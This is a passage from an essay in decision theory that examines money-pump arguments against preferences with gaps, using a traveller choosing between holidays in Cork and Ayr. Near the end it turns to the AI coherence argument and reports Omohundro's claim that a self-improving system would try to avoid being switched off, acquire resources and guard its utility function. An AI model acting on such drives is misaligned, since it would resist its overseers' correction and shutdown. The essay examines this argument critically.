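Someone might blame the swap back instead. At offer 2, Nora could assume that she chose rationally at offer 1, which would be true only if she now stays with Ayr. Gustafsson replies that she can no longer get Cork for free, so the loss of that option is a sunk cost. He adds that if she pays, she will regret the swap to Ayr and not the swap back, because in swapping back she only turned down a holiday that she doesn't prefer to the one she got.

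The derivation leads to a rule of caution:

If X− is a souring of X, and an agent does not prefer Y to X−, the agent should not give up X for a later choice between X− and Y.

Gustafsson also gives a shorter argument for caution. If Nora gives up Cork, she might end up paying the fee, and she has nothing to gain because she doesn't prefer Ayr to Cork.

A cautious Nora declines the first offer and keeps Cork, so the rule protects her from Chang's pump, but it does not protect her in every case. In a problem that Peter Hammond published in 1988, one initial choice leads to a decision between Ayr and Cork with a fee, and the other leads to a decision between Cork and Ayr with a fee. After either choice, she may pay a fee that she could have avoided, and being cautious gives her no reason to prefer one choice to the other. But the travel agent can't be sure of collecting a fee here either, because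 she may take the holiday without one.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson exploits the agent's rule of caution to force a loss. Nora again holds a booking for Cork and knows that she will face up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cork with a €5 fee (A−) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Cork with a €10 fee (A−−) | Offer 3 |
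| 3 | Ayr (B) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Ayr with a €5 fee (B−) | Cork, free of charge (A) |

She prefers a lower fee on the same holiday, but has a gap between every version of Cork here and every version of Ayr. Working backwards:

- Offer 4: she has a gap between Cork and Ayr with the fee, so she might take either.
- Offer 3: if she refuses free Ayr, she might end up with Ayr and a fee, and the alternative, Cork, is not something she prefers to that. The rule of caution requires her to accept Ayr.
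- Offer 2: accepting would give her Cork with a €10 fee, and refusing would lead to Ayr. She has a gap between these, so she might do either.
- Offer 1: if she refuses, she might end up paying €10 for Cork, and the alternative, Ayr, is not something she prefers to that. The rule of caution requires her to pay €5 now.

She pays for a holiday that she could have kept by saying no four times. She knows this from the start, but she predicts that she would accept Ayr at offer 3, so she doesn't expect to keep Cork for free.

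The professor was required to accept every offer in his pump, but Nora may rationally refuse offer 2 and continue. Gustafsson shows that the argument still doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake. She can't reach offer 4 without a mistake, because if she could, she might choose either holiday there, and refusing offer 3 would therefore have been a mistake. If she can reach offer 3 without a mistake, she will accept Ayr there, and the reasoning above applies to offers 2 and 1. If she can't, she must accept offer 2 and pay €10, which is worse than paying €5. In both cases, refusing offer 1 is a mistake.

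Nora can lose more than €5. If small differences in price do not change her preferences, the travel agent can set up many rounds of the pump with gradually smaller fees, and ask her at the start for a large sum to cancel them all.

Gustafsson concludes that Nora's preferences were irrational, and that she should have been indifferent between the holidays or preferred one of them. He thinks of a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, so she need not keep a ranking of every pair in her head. He likens this to a calculator, which has a method for working out the sum of any two numbers and doesn't store every sum.

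The argument would not determine which holiday Nora should prefer, since she escapes the pump whether she settles on Cork or on Ayr. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar point about economists who try to measure people's welfare by correcting their inconsistent choices. In one of Thoma's examples, someone chooses between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. Thoma grants that people ought to have complete preferences, but argues that both the theory and their existing attitudes may leave open how they should complete them. Until someone has completed their preferences, it may be indeterminate which flat would be better for them.

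### The premises that carry the weight

Gustafsson's argument against gaps shares most of its premises with his argument against cycles, including backward induction and the irrationality of knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. Someone who accepts those two can still reject the conclusion by denying one of the following:

- Symmetrical insensitivity: if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
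- The rule of caution, which rests on rational decomposition, future-choice independence and the claim that making both swaps is irrational, as well as on separability.
- Decision-tree separability, which also does work of its own at offers 2 and 4, where it lets Nora choose either way.

The pump needs symmetrical insensitivity because both holidays appear in soured versions. Suppose Nora's gap survived fees on Cork, but any fee on Ayr made her prefer Cork. She would then keep Cork at offer 4, so offer 3 would become a choice between Ayr and free Cork. Refusing the first two offers could then lead only to a free holiday, so she would have no reason to pay.

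Gustafsson defends the premise by arguing that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and that if this perplexity remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is. A stronger defence is available if two utility functions represent Nora's preferences. One ranks Cork above Ayr and the other ranks Ayr above Cork, each by some margin. A fee that lowers each score by less than the smaller margin changes neither ranking, whichever holiday it applies to. There may be exceptions, such as a person who can't compare her life with never having existed, since never having existed has no worse version. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that an agent could face in some decision. Denying the premise would therefore protect only a few unusual gaps from the argument, so an opponent does better to concede it.

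### Caution when the options are hard to compare

Gustafsson's shorter argument for caution is that refusing Ayr at offer 3 has a possible downside and no upside. This is sound for an agent like Ian, who is indifferent between the two holidays. If he refuses Ayr, the best he can get is Cork, which he likes exactly as much, and he risks getting something worse. But refusing may have an upside for Nora, who has a preferential gap between the two. She doesn't prefer Cork to Ayr, but one of her two ways of valuing the holidays may rank Cork far higher.

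Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that Cork scores 500 on Nora's first utility function and 200 on her second, that Ayr scores 200 and 500, and that each euro is worth one unit on both. Ayr with the €5 fee then scores 195 and 495. Suppose also that Nora can assign a probability p to her keeping Cork at offer 4. The expected scores of refusing Ayr at offer 3 are

500p + 195(1 − p) on the first function, and 200p + 495(1 − p) on the second.

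The second is always below 500, so that function favours accepting Ayr. But the first is above 200 whenever p is greater than 5/305, or about 1.6%. Unless Nora is almost certain that she would take Ayr with the fee, she has a gap between accepting Ayr and refusing it, and her preferences don't require caution. If she is certain that she would keep Cork, offer 3 is a choice between Ayr and Cork, but the rule still requires her to take Ayr because of a fee she is certain she would never pay.

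This undermines the shorter argument but not the six-step derivation. Gustafsson points out that the derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so he thinks it is no less plausible when the agent is certain what it would do. Someone who finds the rule implausible in such cases must therefore reject one of the principles behind it.

### Can a sequence be worse than its parts?

One candidate is rational decomposition, to which Włodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample in 2012. In his example, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts Ayr first, then Cork, then Cork with the fee. The other puts Cork first, then Cork with the fee, then Ayr. The first ranking supports swapping Cork for Ayr, and the second supports swapping Ayr for Cork with the fee, but both rank Cork with the fee below Cork, which the agent had at the start. On this account, each swap is defensible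 on its own, but making both is not, because no single ranking supports both.

Gustafsson objects that the agent in the original example doesn't look ahead. Rabinowicz suggested amending the example so that the agent is wrongly confident that it would stay with Ayr. Gustafsson answers this version with his main argument, that a rule forbidding only the sequence would not guide the agent at any moment.

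*Choosing how to choose* (2025) provides a parallel from the theory of imprecise beliefs, where a set of probability functions represents what an agent thinks. One of its theorems concerns agents who rule out an option only if another is better on every function in the set. Under certain conditions, they should not pick at random among the remaining options, even though nothing counts against any one of them. There can thus be reasons against a way of picking that are not reasons against any particular pick. Rational decomposition excludes such reasons, though the theorem is not about money pumps. The theorem also leaves Gustafsson's question about guidance open, because a way of picking can keep Nora from a loss only if it still guides her when she reaches the later choice, and according to separability it should not.

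An opponent could instead reject future-choice independence and say that the swap to Ayr is irrational only if Nora later swaps back. Gustafsson suggested this himself in 2016, but now considers it implausible. It implies that two people with the same beliefs, preferences and plans could make the same choice at the same moment, yet only one would be rational, because the other later swaps back.

### Letting earlier offers count

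The most direct reply is to reject separability. Nora can say that once she has refused Ayr for free, it would be irrational to accept Ayr with a fee. She would then keep Cork at offer 4, and could safely refuse every earlier offer.

This requires much less of Nora than it would of the professor, who has to turn down a contract that he prefers to the one he holds if he is to escape his pump by sticking to a plan. Nora only has to choose a particular option when she has no preference. In 1995 Rabinowicz described a similar policy of following your plan as long as you do not prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach, and accepts that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires it. The derivation fails only if departing from the plan would be irrational, so it isn't enough for Nora to have the habit of keeping to her plans, or to be sure that she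 will.

He doubts that it would be. Suppose Nora planned to keep Cork and is now at offer 4. Her only reason for not planning to take Ayr with the fee was presumably that she could have had Ayr without it. That option is gone, so the reason no longer applies, and she never preferred Cork to Ayr with the fee. Another traveller with the same preferences who faced only this last choice could take either holiday. Anyone who rejects separability must explain why Nora, who now has the same options, may not. Whether this difficulty is serious enough to reject the reply depends on whether one thinks an agent's past choices can bear on what it should do next.

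*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability treats agents as though they could not remember their earlier choices. That is not quite right, because Nora may remember that she turned down Ayr, but separability makes the memory irrelevant to whether her next choice is rational. The objection is stronger as a point about what agents will do, because an agent can use its memory of what it has turned down, whether or not rationality requires it to.

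Two replies from 2023 address this question of behaviour. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes preferences that compel an agent to accept a sure loss from preferences that merely allow it, and argues that agents with gaps can avoid both. It shows that when no chance is involved, agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences can't be compelled to accept a sure loss, even if they treat each offer as the last. This is consistent with Gustafsson's argument, because in the Precaution Money Pump, Nora has to pay only if she looks ahead and follows the rule of caution. A short-sighted Nora would refuse to pay at offer 1, because she prefers Cork without the fee. She might later refuse free Ayr and then accept Ayr with a fee, but nothing in her preferences would make her do so.

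*There are no coherence theorems* replies to Chang's pump that an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It also points out that Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas AI researchers use them to predict that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. An AI agent that followed the policy could safely refuse the first offer in Gustafsson's pump, even if he is right that departing from the policy would not be irrational. Having turned down Cork with a €5 fee, it would not pay €10 for Cork. It might then accept free Ayr, but if it refused, it would not pay for Ayr afterwards, so it would end up with one of the two holidays free of charge. We could predict that the agent would pay only if we expected it to follow the rule of caution and disregard what it had already refused.

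## Which decision rules protect an agent with preferential gaps?

An agent that remembers what it has refused can avoid paying in Gustafsson's pump against preferential gaps. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have turned this idea into general rules for choosing with incomplete preferences. No such rule can protect every agent. The professor with cyclic preferences, for example, can avoid the dean's pump only by acting against one of those preferences. The rules therefore assume that the agent's preferences are consistent in some sense, even if they are incomplete.

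### How consistent can incomplete preferences be?

The usual standard is that weak preference should be transitive. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that this standard is too demanding for an agent with preferential gaps, because it can force the agent to compare two options without any good basis.

In Bradley's example, a teacher wants to rank three students but knows each score only to within a range.

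| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two students' ranges in a subject overlap, she treats the students as on a par in that subject. Otherwise, she ranks the student with the higher range above the other.

- She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their ranges in English overlap.
- She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because Carol is better at maths and Bob is better at English.
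- She does not rank Ann and Carol against each other, because their ranges overlap in both subjects.

Since Ann is above Bob, and Bob is equal to Carol, transitivity requires the teacher to put Ann above Carol. Bradley accepts that she may draw this conclusion but denies that she has to.

Swapping the teacher's labels, so that Ann and Carol are equals and Bob and Carol are hard to compare, doesn't help, because transitivity would then require her to rank Carol above Bob. A better objection to her ranking is that both ends of Ann's range are five points above Carol's in each subject, which is some evidence that Ann is the better student. The teacher could use this evidence to supply the missing comparison, as the coffee drinker could use his kitchen scale. The example therefore makes her ranking understandable, but it doesn't show that she would keep it if she thought harder.

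Bradley's alternative to transitivity is Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976:

If x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ, then not xₙ ≻ x₁.

Under this condition, the teacher cannot rank Carol above Ann, because she ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol. But she may leave Ann and Carol unranked. Suzumura proved that preferences meet this condition exactly when one could fill in all the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking without changing any preference or indifference the agent already has. The teacher could do this by ranking Ann first and tying Bob and Carol for second.

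Gustafsson calls this condition strong acyclicity. Gaps alone can't violate it, because an agent with a gap between two options weakly prefers neither to the other, so the gap can't form part of a cycle.

### Choosing from a menu

Suppose that the teacher has one prize to award. Bradley compares three rules for choosing:

- Optimality permits an option if the agent likes it at least as much as every other available option.
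- Maximality permits an option if the agent prefers no other available option to it.
- Strong maximality works by elimination. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another. It then eliminates any option that it likes exactly as much as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to eliminate. It may choose any option that is left.

The rules give the teacher different advice.

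| Candidates | Optimality | Maximality | Strong maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Carol | Nobody | Either | Either |
| Bob and Carol | Either | Either | Either |
| Ann, Bob and Carol | Nobody | Ann or Carol | Ann |

Optimality is too strict, because it forbids every choice when the teacher has a gap between two students. Maximality avoids this problem, but when all three students are candidates, it permits Carol and excludes Bob, although the teacher considers them equally good. Bradley thinks that if two available options are equally good, a rule should permit both or exclude both. Strong maximality meets this requirement by excluding Bob, because he is worse than Ann, and then Carol, because she and Bob are equally good.

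One might object that strong maximality brings back the transitivity of indifference, because it treats everything linked by a chain of indifferences alike. Bradley hopes that describing the rule as a series of eliminations will ease this worry. The description shows that the teacher can apply the rule without thinking about transitivity, but the rule still excludes the same students.

Bob's role is also odd, because the teacher may choose Carol over Ann when they are the only candidates but not when Bob, who can't win, also enters. If the comparison with Bob is a reason to reject Carol, the teacher already had that reason before he entered, because she knew his scores. She should then have ranked Ann above Carol all along, as transitivity requires.

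This difficulty does not affect agents with transitive preferences. Bradley proves that maximality and strong maximality permit the same options for these agents. If Nora can choose between Cork, Ayr and Cork with the dinner voucher (Cork+), both rules exclude Cork and permit either of the others.

Bradley also proves that on finite sets, strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Suppose the woman with the Fabergé egg prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but is indifferent between the album and either of them. She first eliminates the egg. She then eliminates the album because it is as good as the egg, and the egg with the dollar because it is as good as the album, so she has no options left.

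### Remembering what one has refused

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. This policy stops Nora from paying the fee in Chang's two-offer pump.

Thornley also argued that the policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference. The proof has three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
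- It knows in advance what offers it will receive.
- It can use backward induction.

Suppose that the agent can take A now, or wait and choose between B and C.

1. If B and C were both worse than A, the agent would foresee this and take A. So if it waits, at least one of them is not worse than A.
2. Suppose that the policy then makes it act against a preference. The policy must forbid one option, say B, because A ≻ B, and leave only C, although B ≻ C.
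3. By transitivity, A ≻ C.
4. Both B and C are then worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning covers longer series of offers. Suppose the policy permits x and the agent prefers y to x. If the policy forbade y, the agent would have turned down some option z that it prefers to y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers z to x, so the policy would forbid x too. The policy therefore never permits an option while forbidding one that the agent prefers to it.

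The professor's case shows why transitivity is necessary. By the time the dean makes the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, the professor has turned down B, the associate professorship. Because he prefers B to C, the policy would forbid him to take C, and he would have to keep A even though he prefers C to A.

The assumption about knowledge also matters. Suppose that Nora exchanges Cork for Ayr, the hotel in Ayr unexpectedly closes, and she can now only choose between Cork with a €5 fee and Cork with a €10 fee. Both are worse than the free trip to Cork that she turned down, so the policy forbids both. She should pay the €5, so the policy needs an exception for such surprises. The loss does not count against her preferences, because she couldn't have foreseen it.

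### Looking ahead to better offers

An agent can also do badly by missing an improvement. Suppose that Nora has booked Cork, and the travel agent tells her that he will make two offers:

1. Exchange Cork for Ayr, free of charge.
2. If she has accepted, exchange Ayr for Cork+, free of charge.

If Nora gives up a booking only for one she prefers, she will refuse the first offer and never receive the second. This rule protects her from paying fees, but here she ends up with Cork when she knew she could have had Cork with a free dinner. Philosophers call this a single-sweetening money pump, although nobody takes money from her.

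Thornley's Caprice Rule deals with both kinds of mistake. It applies to agents with preferences that a set of utility functions can represent. The agent compares whole series of trades by their results and rules out a series if another available series has a result at least as good according to every utility function and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series.

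In this example, Nora can end up with Cork, Ayr or Cork+. The rule excludes Cork because Cork+ is better on both of her functions. She therefore accepts the first offer, after which she may keep Ayr or switch to Cork+. In Chang's pump, the same rule excludes Cork with the fee, so she may end up with Ayr or with Cork without the fee.

The rule can also handle uncertainty about later offers. Suppose the travel agent will make the second offer only if a fair coin lands heads, and Nora would accept it. Exchanging Cork for Ayr is then a lottery with equal chances of Cork+ and Ayr. As before, Cork scores 500 on her first utility function and 200 on her second, while Ayr scores 200 and 500. Each euro is worth one unit, so the €20 voucher gives Cork+ scores of 520 and 220.

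| Choice | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Cork | 500 | 200 |
| Exchange, and accept Cork+ if offered | 360 | 360 |

Neither choice is better on both functions, so the rule permits both. If Nora keeps Cork and the coin lands heads, she will learn that she could have had the voucher. But she did not knowingly give it up, because getting it would have meant risking a trip to Ayr, which one of her functions ranks much lower.

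### Plans, foresight and chance

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, extends these ideas to agents that are Suzumura consistent but may not have transitive preferences. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two conditions. At each choice, the agent considers the plans it can still carry out, and a plan is acceptable only if

1. it passes the test of strong maximality among those plans, and
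2. it was not already worse than another plan at an earlier point.

In Chang's pump, Nora begins with three plans: keep Cork, exchange it for Ayr, or make both swaps and pay the fee. Strong maximality excludes the last plan because it leaves her with Cork minus the fee, which is worse than keeping Cork. Suppose she exchanges Cork for Ayr. She has a gap between Ayr and Cork minus the fee, so both now pass the first condition. The second condition excludes Cork minus the fee because that plan was excluded at the start. Since the second condition only decides between plans that pass the first, Petersen describes it as a tie-breaker that never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

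Petersen's main theorems show when an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if its preferences would permit it to. Petersen considers three types of agent because decision theorists disagree about how to make a series of choices.

A naive agent starts on the plan that currently looks best, without asking whether it will change its mind, and reconsiders at every step. This is risky for someone with cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that in the standard version of the dean's pump, a naive professor may plan to exchange A for C and C for B, and then stop. But once he holds B, he prefers A−, so he pays to get back the contract he started with. Petersen proves that when no chance is involved, this can't happen to a Suzumura-consistent agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality. Any plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries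 it out, and any plan it later finds acceptable was acceptable at the start.

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which is hard to apply when the agent can't predict how it will choose between two options it doesn't rank. In 1995, Włodek Rabinowicz proposed solving this by splitting the problem into cases. The agent assumes it will choose one of the options and works out what to do now, repeats this for the other option, and then picks the better overall result.

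Splitting is not enough if the agent uses ordinary strong maximality. Suppose the teacher must first decide whether to give the prize to Ann, and if she doesn't, she will choose between Bob and Carol. If she assumes that she would choose Bob, she gives the prize to Ann. If she assumes that she would choose Carol, she may pass over Ann, because she doesn't rank Ann and Carol. When she then compares the results of the two cases, Ann and Carol, strong maximality doesn't exclude Carol, because Bob is no longer among the options. So Carol might win, although strong maximality would exclude her if the teacher considered all three students together. Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents such results.

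A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else. It therefore avoids sure losses, as long as the original plan was good.

The table shows when Dynamic Strong Maximality protects each type of agent.

| Agent | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Always | If the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
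| Sophisticated | Always | Always |
| Resolute | Always | Always |

The restriction on naive agents rarely matters in everyday decisions. It excludes variants of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to make a certain choice later. The chance of finding money then depends on the agent's plan.

These results show that preferential gaps do not by themselves expose an agent to losses it can foresee, if the agent has precise probabilities, stable preferences and knowledge of what it might face. They do not settle whether an agent that follows such a rule will gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps. That depends partly on what happens when it encounters options it had not considered.

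### Should past options matter?

Under these rules, two agents with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because one turned something down earlier. This seems to conflict with decision-tree separability, which says that what is rational depends only on what an agent can still reach. Gustafsson regards such policies as forms of resolute choice, and *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six ways of being resolute. Most are meant for someone like the professor, who plans to keep A but prefers C when the dean makes the last offer.

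- The professor could stick to his plan against his own preference. Gustafsson objects that this preference already takes account of everything he cares about. One might answer that having a plan gets him A, whereas without one he would have paid for it. But by the last offer, he is no longer choosing between having a plan and not having one. He is choosing between A and C, and he prefers C.
- He could change his preferences when he makes the plan, so that he now wants to keep A. But he then escapes only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise.
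- He could make himself unable to break the plan. Gustafsson replies that people who make plans are usually still able to break them. A device that removed this ability would be a further option, which the dean's original offers do not include.
- He could care about keeping to his plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about either for its own sake. By the last offer, the reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and any opportunities that the professor has lost are sunk costs.

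These objections are strong against the professor, but Nora needs only the Conservative Approach, which lets her drop a plan whenever she prefers to and so never requires her to act against her preferences. Gustafsson doubts that departing from such a plan would be irrational, but this counts only against making the approach a requirement of rationality. He accepts that the approach is otherwise compatible with separability, so Nora can still follow it as a policy.

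Someone who has a gap between two options needs something other than a preference to decide between them. Nora could toss a coin or take whichever holiday comes first in the alphabet. Both methods are compatible with separability, which permits her to choose either holiday. She could also decide by remembering what she turned down, which has the advantage of preventing a sure loss. This differs from the usual sunk-cost fallacy because Nora has no present preference between the holidays for the past to outweigh, whereas someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive has a present wish to leave.

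Nora can break a tie in this way and still have a preferential gap. Gustafsson argues that if people have to replace their gaps with preferences to escape money pumps, the gaps were irrational to begin with. But suppose Nora keeps Ayr today because she gave up a free trip to Cork for it. If she has turned nothing down next year and is offered a choice between Ayr and Cork with a €5 fee, she might choose Cork. Her history affects which holiday she takes, but she still has no preference between them.

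This defence does not show that the policy gives Nora a reason at the moment she applies it. When she keeps Ayr instead of paying for Cork, she gets nothing she prefers to the alternative. The benefit comes from following the policy throughout, because it rules out the combination of choices that would waste €5 and never makes her give up anything she prefers. Gustafsson could accept this and still call it irrational to give up Cork, because his rule of caution forbids the exchange whatever Nora does next. But if she reliably keeps Ayr, she pays no fee and does not end up with a holiday she likes less, so his criticism would have to rest on the principles behind the rule.

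### Gambles between incomparable prizes

To apply any of these rules when chance is involved, an agent has to know which gambles are worse than others. Which gambles are worse can be controversial even when the agent knows exactly what it prefers among the prizes. Suppose Ayr+ is Ayr with a dinner voucher, and Nora has a preferential gap between each version of Cork and each version of Ayr. A travel company offers her a ticket whose prize depends on the toss of a fair coin.

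| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cork | Ayr |
| Reversed | Ayr | Cork |
| Sweetened | Ayr+ | Cork+ |

Should she prefer the sweetened ticket to the plain one? It gives her the same chance of each destination, plus a free dinner whatever happens. Yet however the coin lands, she will not prefer the sweetened ticket's prize to the plain ticket's. If it lands heads, for example, she has a gap between Ayr+ and Cork. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe it as a conflict between two principles.

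- Stochastic dominance: prefer gamble G to gamble H if, for every possible prize X, G is at least as likely as H to give you something that you like at least as much as X, and for some X, it is more likely to.
- Statewise maximality: if you may rationally have preferences on which G never gives you a better prize than H, whatever happens, then you may rationally lack a preference for G over H.

Stochastic dominance requires Nora to prefer the sweetened ticket, while statewise maximality permits her not to.

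One argument for statewise maximality is based on what Nora would prefer if she knew how the coin had landed. She knows she would not then prefer the prize on the sweetened ticket, so she may defer to her better-informed self and have no preference now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always defer in this way. Suppose one ticket gives her Cork+ on heads and Cork on tails, and another does the reverse. She knows she would not be indifferent between the prizes once the coin had landed, but she should be indifferent between the tickets now. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why we should defer to our better-informed selves when they lack a preference, but not when they lack indifference.

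Another argument is that the point of choosing well between gambles is to get prizes one prefers, and the sweetened ticket can't give Nora a prize she prefers to the one on the plain ticket. This suggests that she should ignore any result in which she has a gap between the prizes, as though they were tied, and decide by the others. Francis and Gustafsson show that this would lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose there are three equally likely results.

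| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Cork+ | Ayr | Cork |
| G₂ | Cork | Cork+ | Ayr |
| G₃ | Ayr | Cork | Cork+ |

G₁ gives Nora a better prize than G₂ in result 1, and she has a preferential gap between their prizes in the other two results. If she ignores the gaps, she must prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, she must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of result 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of result 3. She would then be vulnerable to the same money pump as the professor.

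Treating gaps as ties would also give the wrong answer when the travel agent's second offer depends on a coin. Exchanging Cork for Ayr would get Nora a better holiday on heads, and there is a gap on tails, so if gaps were ties she would have to prefer the exchange. But her first utility function assigns 360 to the exchange and 500 to keeping Cork.

Francis and Gustafsson prefer to look at the considerations that make each prize attractive. Suppose someone has a preferential gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. The plain gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The sweetened gamble makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar in salary either way. Both gambles offer the same prospect of fulfilment, and the sweetened one offers more money, so everything she cares about either favours it or is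 neutral.

This way of thinking also explains how someone can prefer one gamble to another without preferring any of its prizes to any of the other's. A job might come with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or with a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If the value of an extra dollar or an extra day doesn't depend on how much money or holiday someone already has, the fixed package is better than the coin toss in both respects, even for someone who has a preferential gap between it and each of the other two packages.

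They also give a direct argument for stochastic dominance in these cases. It assumes that weak preference is transitive, and that Nora can ignore any result in which two gambles give the same prize. It also assumes that if one prize is at least as good as another in every way she cares about, she doesn't mind which she gets on heads and which on tails. Let "nothing" be a cancelled holiday without a refund, which is worse than both Cork and Ayr in every way. Suppose again that there are three equally likely results.

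| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Cork | Ayr | Nothing |
| H₂ | Nothing | Ayr | Cork |
| H₃ | Ayr | Nothing | Cork |
| H₄ | Ayr | Cork | Nothing |

1. H₁ and H₂ differ only in which result gives Cork and which gives nothing, so Nora is indifferent between them.
2. H₂ and H₃ differ only in the positions of Ayr and nothing, so she is indifferent between them too.
3. H₃ and H₄ differ only in the positions of Cork and nothing, so the same applies.
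4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between H₁ and H₄. Both give nothing in result 3, so she can ignore it. She therefore doesn't mind whether Cork goes with the first result and Ayr with the second, or the other way round.
5. So she is indifferent between the plain ticket and the reversed one.
6. The sweetened ticket is better than the reversed one however the coin lands, so she prefers it to the reversed ticket. By transitivity, she prefers it to the plain ticket as well.

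The assumption about heads and tails applies only to prizes that Nora can compare in every respect. Opaque sweetening is a problem because she can't compare Cork with Ayr, so the assumption doesn't already contain the conclusion. Someone who rejects it would have to doubt ordinary reasoning about probabilities even in easy cases.

Transitivity is a more natural assumption to challenge, and Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that it may be less compelling if preferential gaps are rational. On Bradley's view, Nora only has to be Suzumura consistent. If she is indifferent between the plain and reversed tickets, she can't like the plain ticket at least as much as the sweetened one, but she can have a preferential gap between them. Strong maximality would then permit either the plain or the sweetened ticket if only those two were available. If the reversed ticket were available too, she would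 eliminate it because the sweetened one is better, and then eliminate the plain ticket because it is as good as the reversed one.

An agent that compares options by their expected values under several utility functions will respect stochastic dominance. Under both of Nora's functions, the plain ticket has an expected value of 350 and the sweetened one 370, so the Caprice Rule excludes the plain ticket whenever the sweetened one is available.

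A traveller who follows statewise maximality runs a greater risk. Suppose she holds the sweetened ticket, and the company offers to swap it for the plain one, then the plain one for the reversed one. She may lack a preference in each exchange and so accept both. She would then have the same destinations on heads and tails as when she started, but no voucher. Under Thornley's policy, she would refuse the second exchange, because the reversed ticket is worse than the sweetened one she gave up, however the coin lands. The policy would not rule out the first exchange, in which she gives up a guaranteed free dinner, unless she also accepts stochastic dominance.

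## Do the theorems cited for AI coherence say what is claimed?

According to the coherence argument, advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers, because any other agent would be open to sure losses. Its proponents often cite theorems in support, but none of the usual ones shows that an agent with preferential gaps must risk a sure loss. Most of them assume that the agent has complete preferences, and the rest are about its beliefs.

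### The argument and its history

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who predicted in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that AI systems able to improve themselves would all come to resemble the rational agent of economics, whether they began as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers. He looked for what he called vulnerabilities, which waste an agent's time, energy, matter or space. He chose this approach over starting from axioms because an AI system with a complicated history might not obey them.

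One of Omohundro's examples is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives around in circles. He argued that animals can keep such flaws because evolution removes only the ones that matter in situations they actually face. He described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A self-improving system, he argued, would search for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them. The next month, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he said that the expected utility theorem had already established the key point: an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to losing resources for nothing.

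In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro then argues that a maximiser would have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A program that values winning chess games can't win any after someone switches it off, so it will try to stay on, even if its programmer never considered the possibility. It can win more games with more matter and energy, so it may want to build a spaceship to get them. It will also protect its utility function, because a version of itself with different goals would win fewer games. In the abstract of a later paper, "The Basic AI Drives", posted on his website Self-Aware Systems (2007), he allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly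 philosophical, and set out to formalise them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, extended the first half of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No relative value of the two fruits justifies all her trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

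Yudkowsky wrote that a large family of theorems all show that if an agent does not give up things it wants for nothing, we can view it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. He concluded that an advanced AI would, by default, look to us roughly like an expected-utility maximiser. He acknowledged that his examples were not proofs, and named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. Writers on the forum LessWrong were still linking to his essay in March 2026.

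*Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* breaks the reasoning into premises along these lines:

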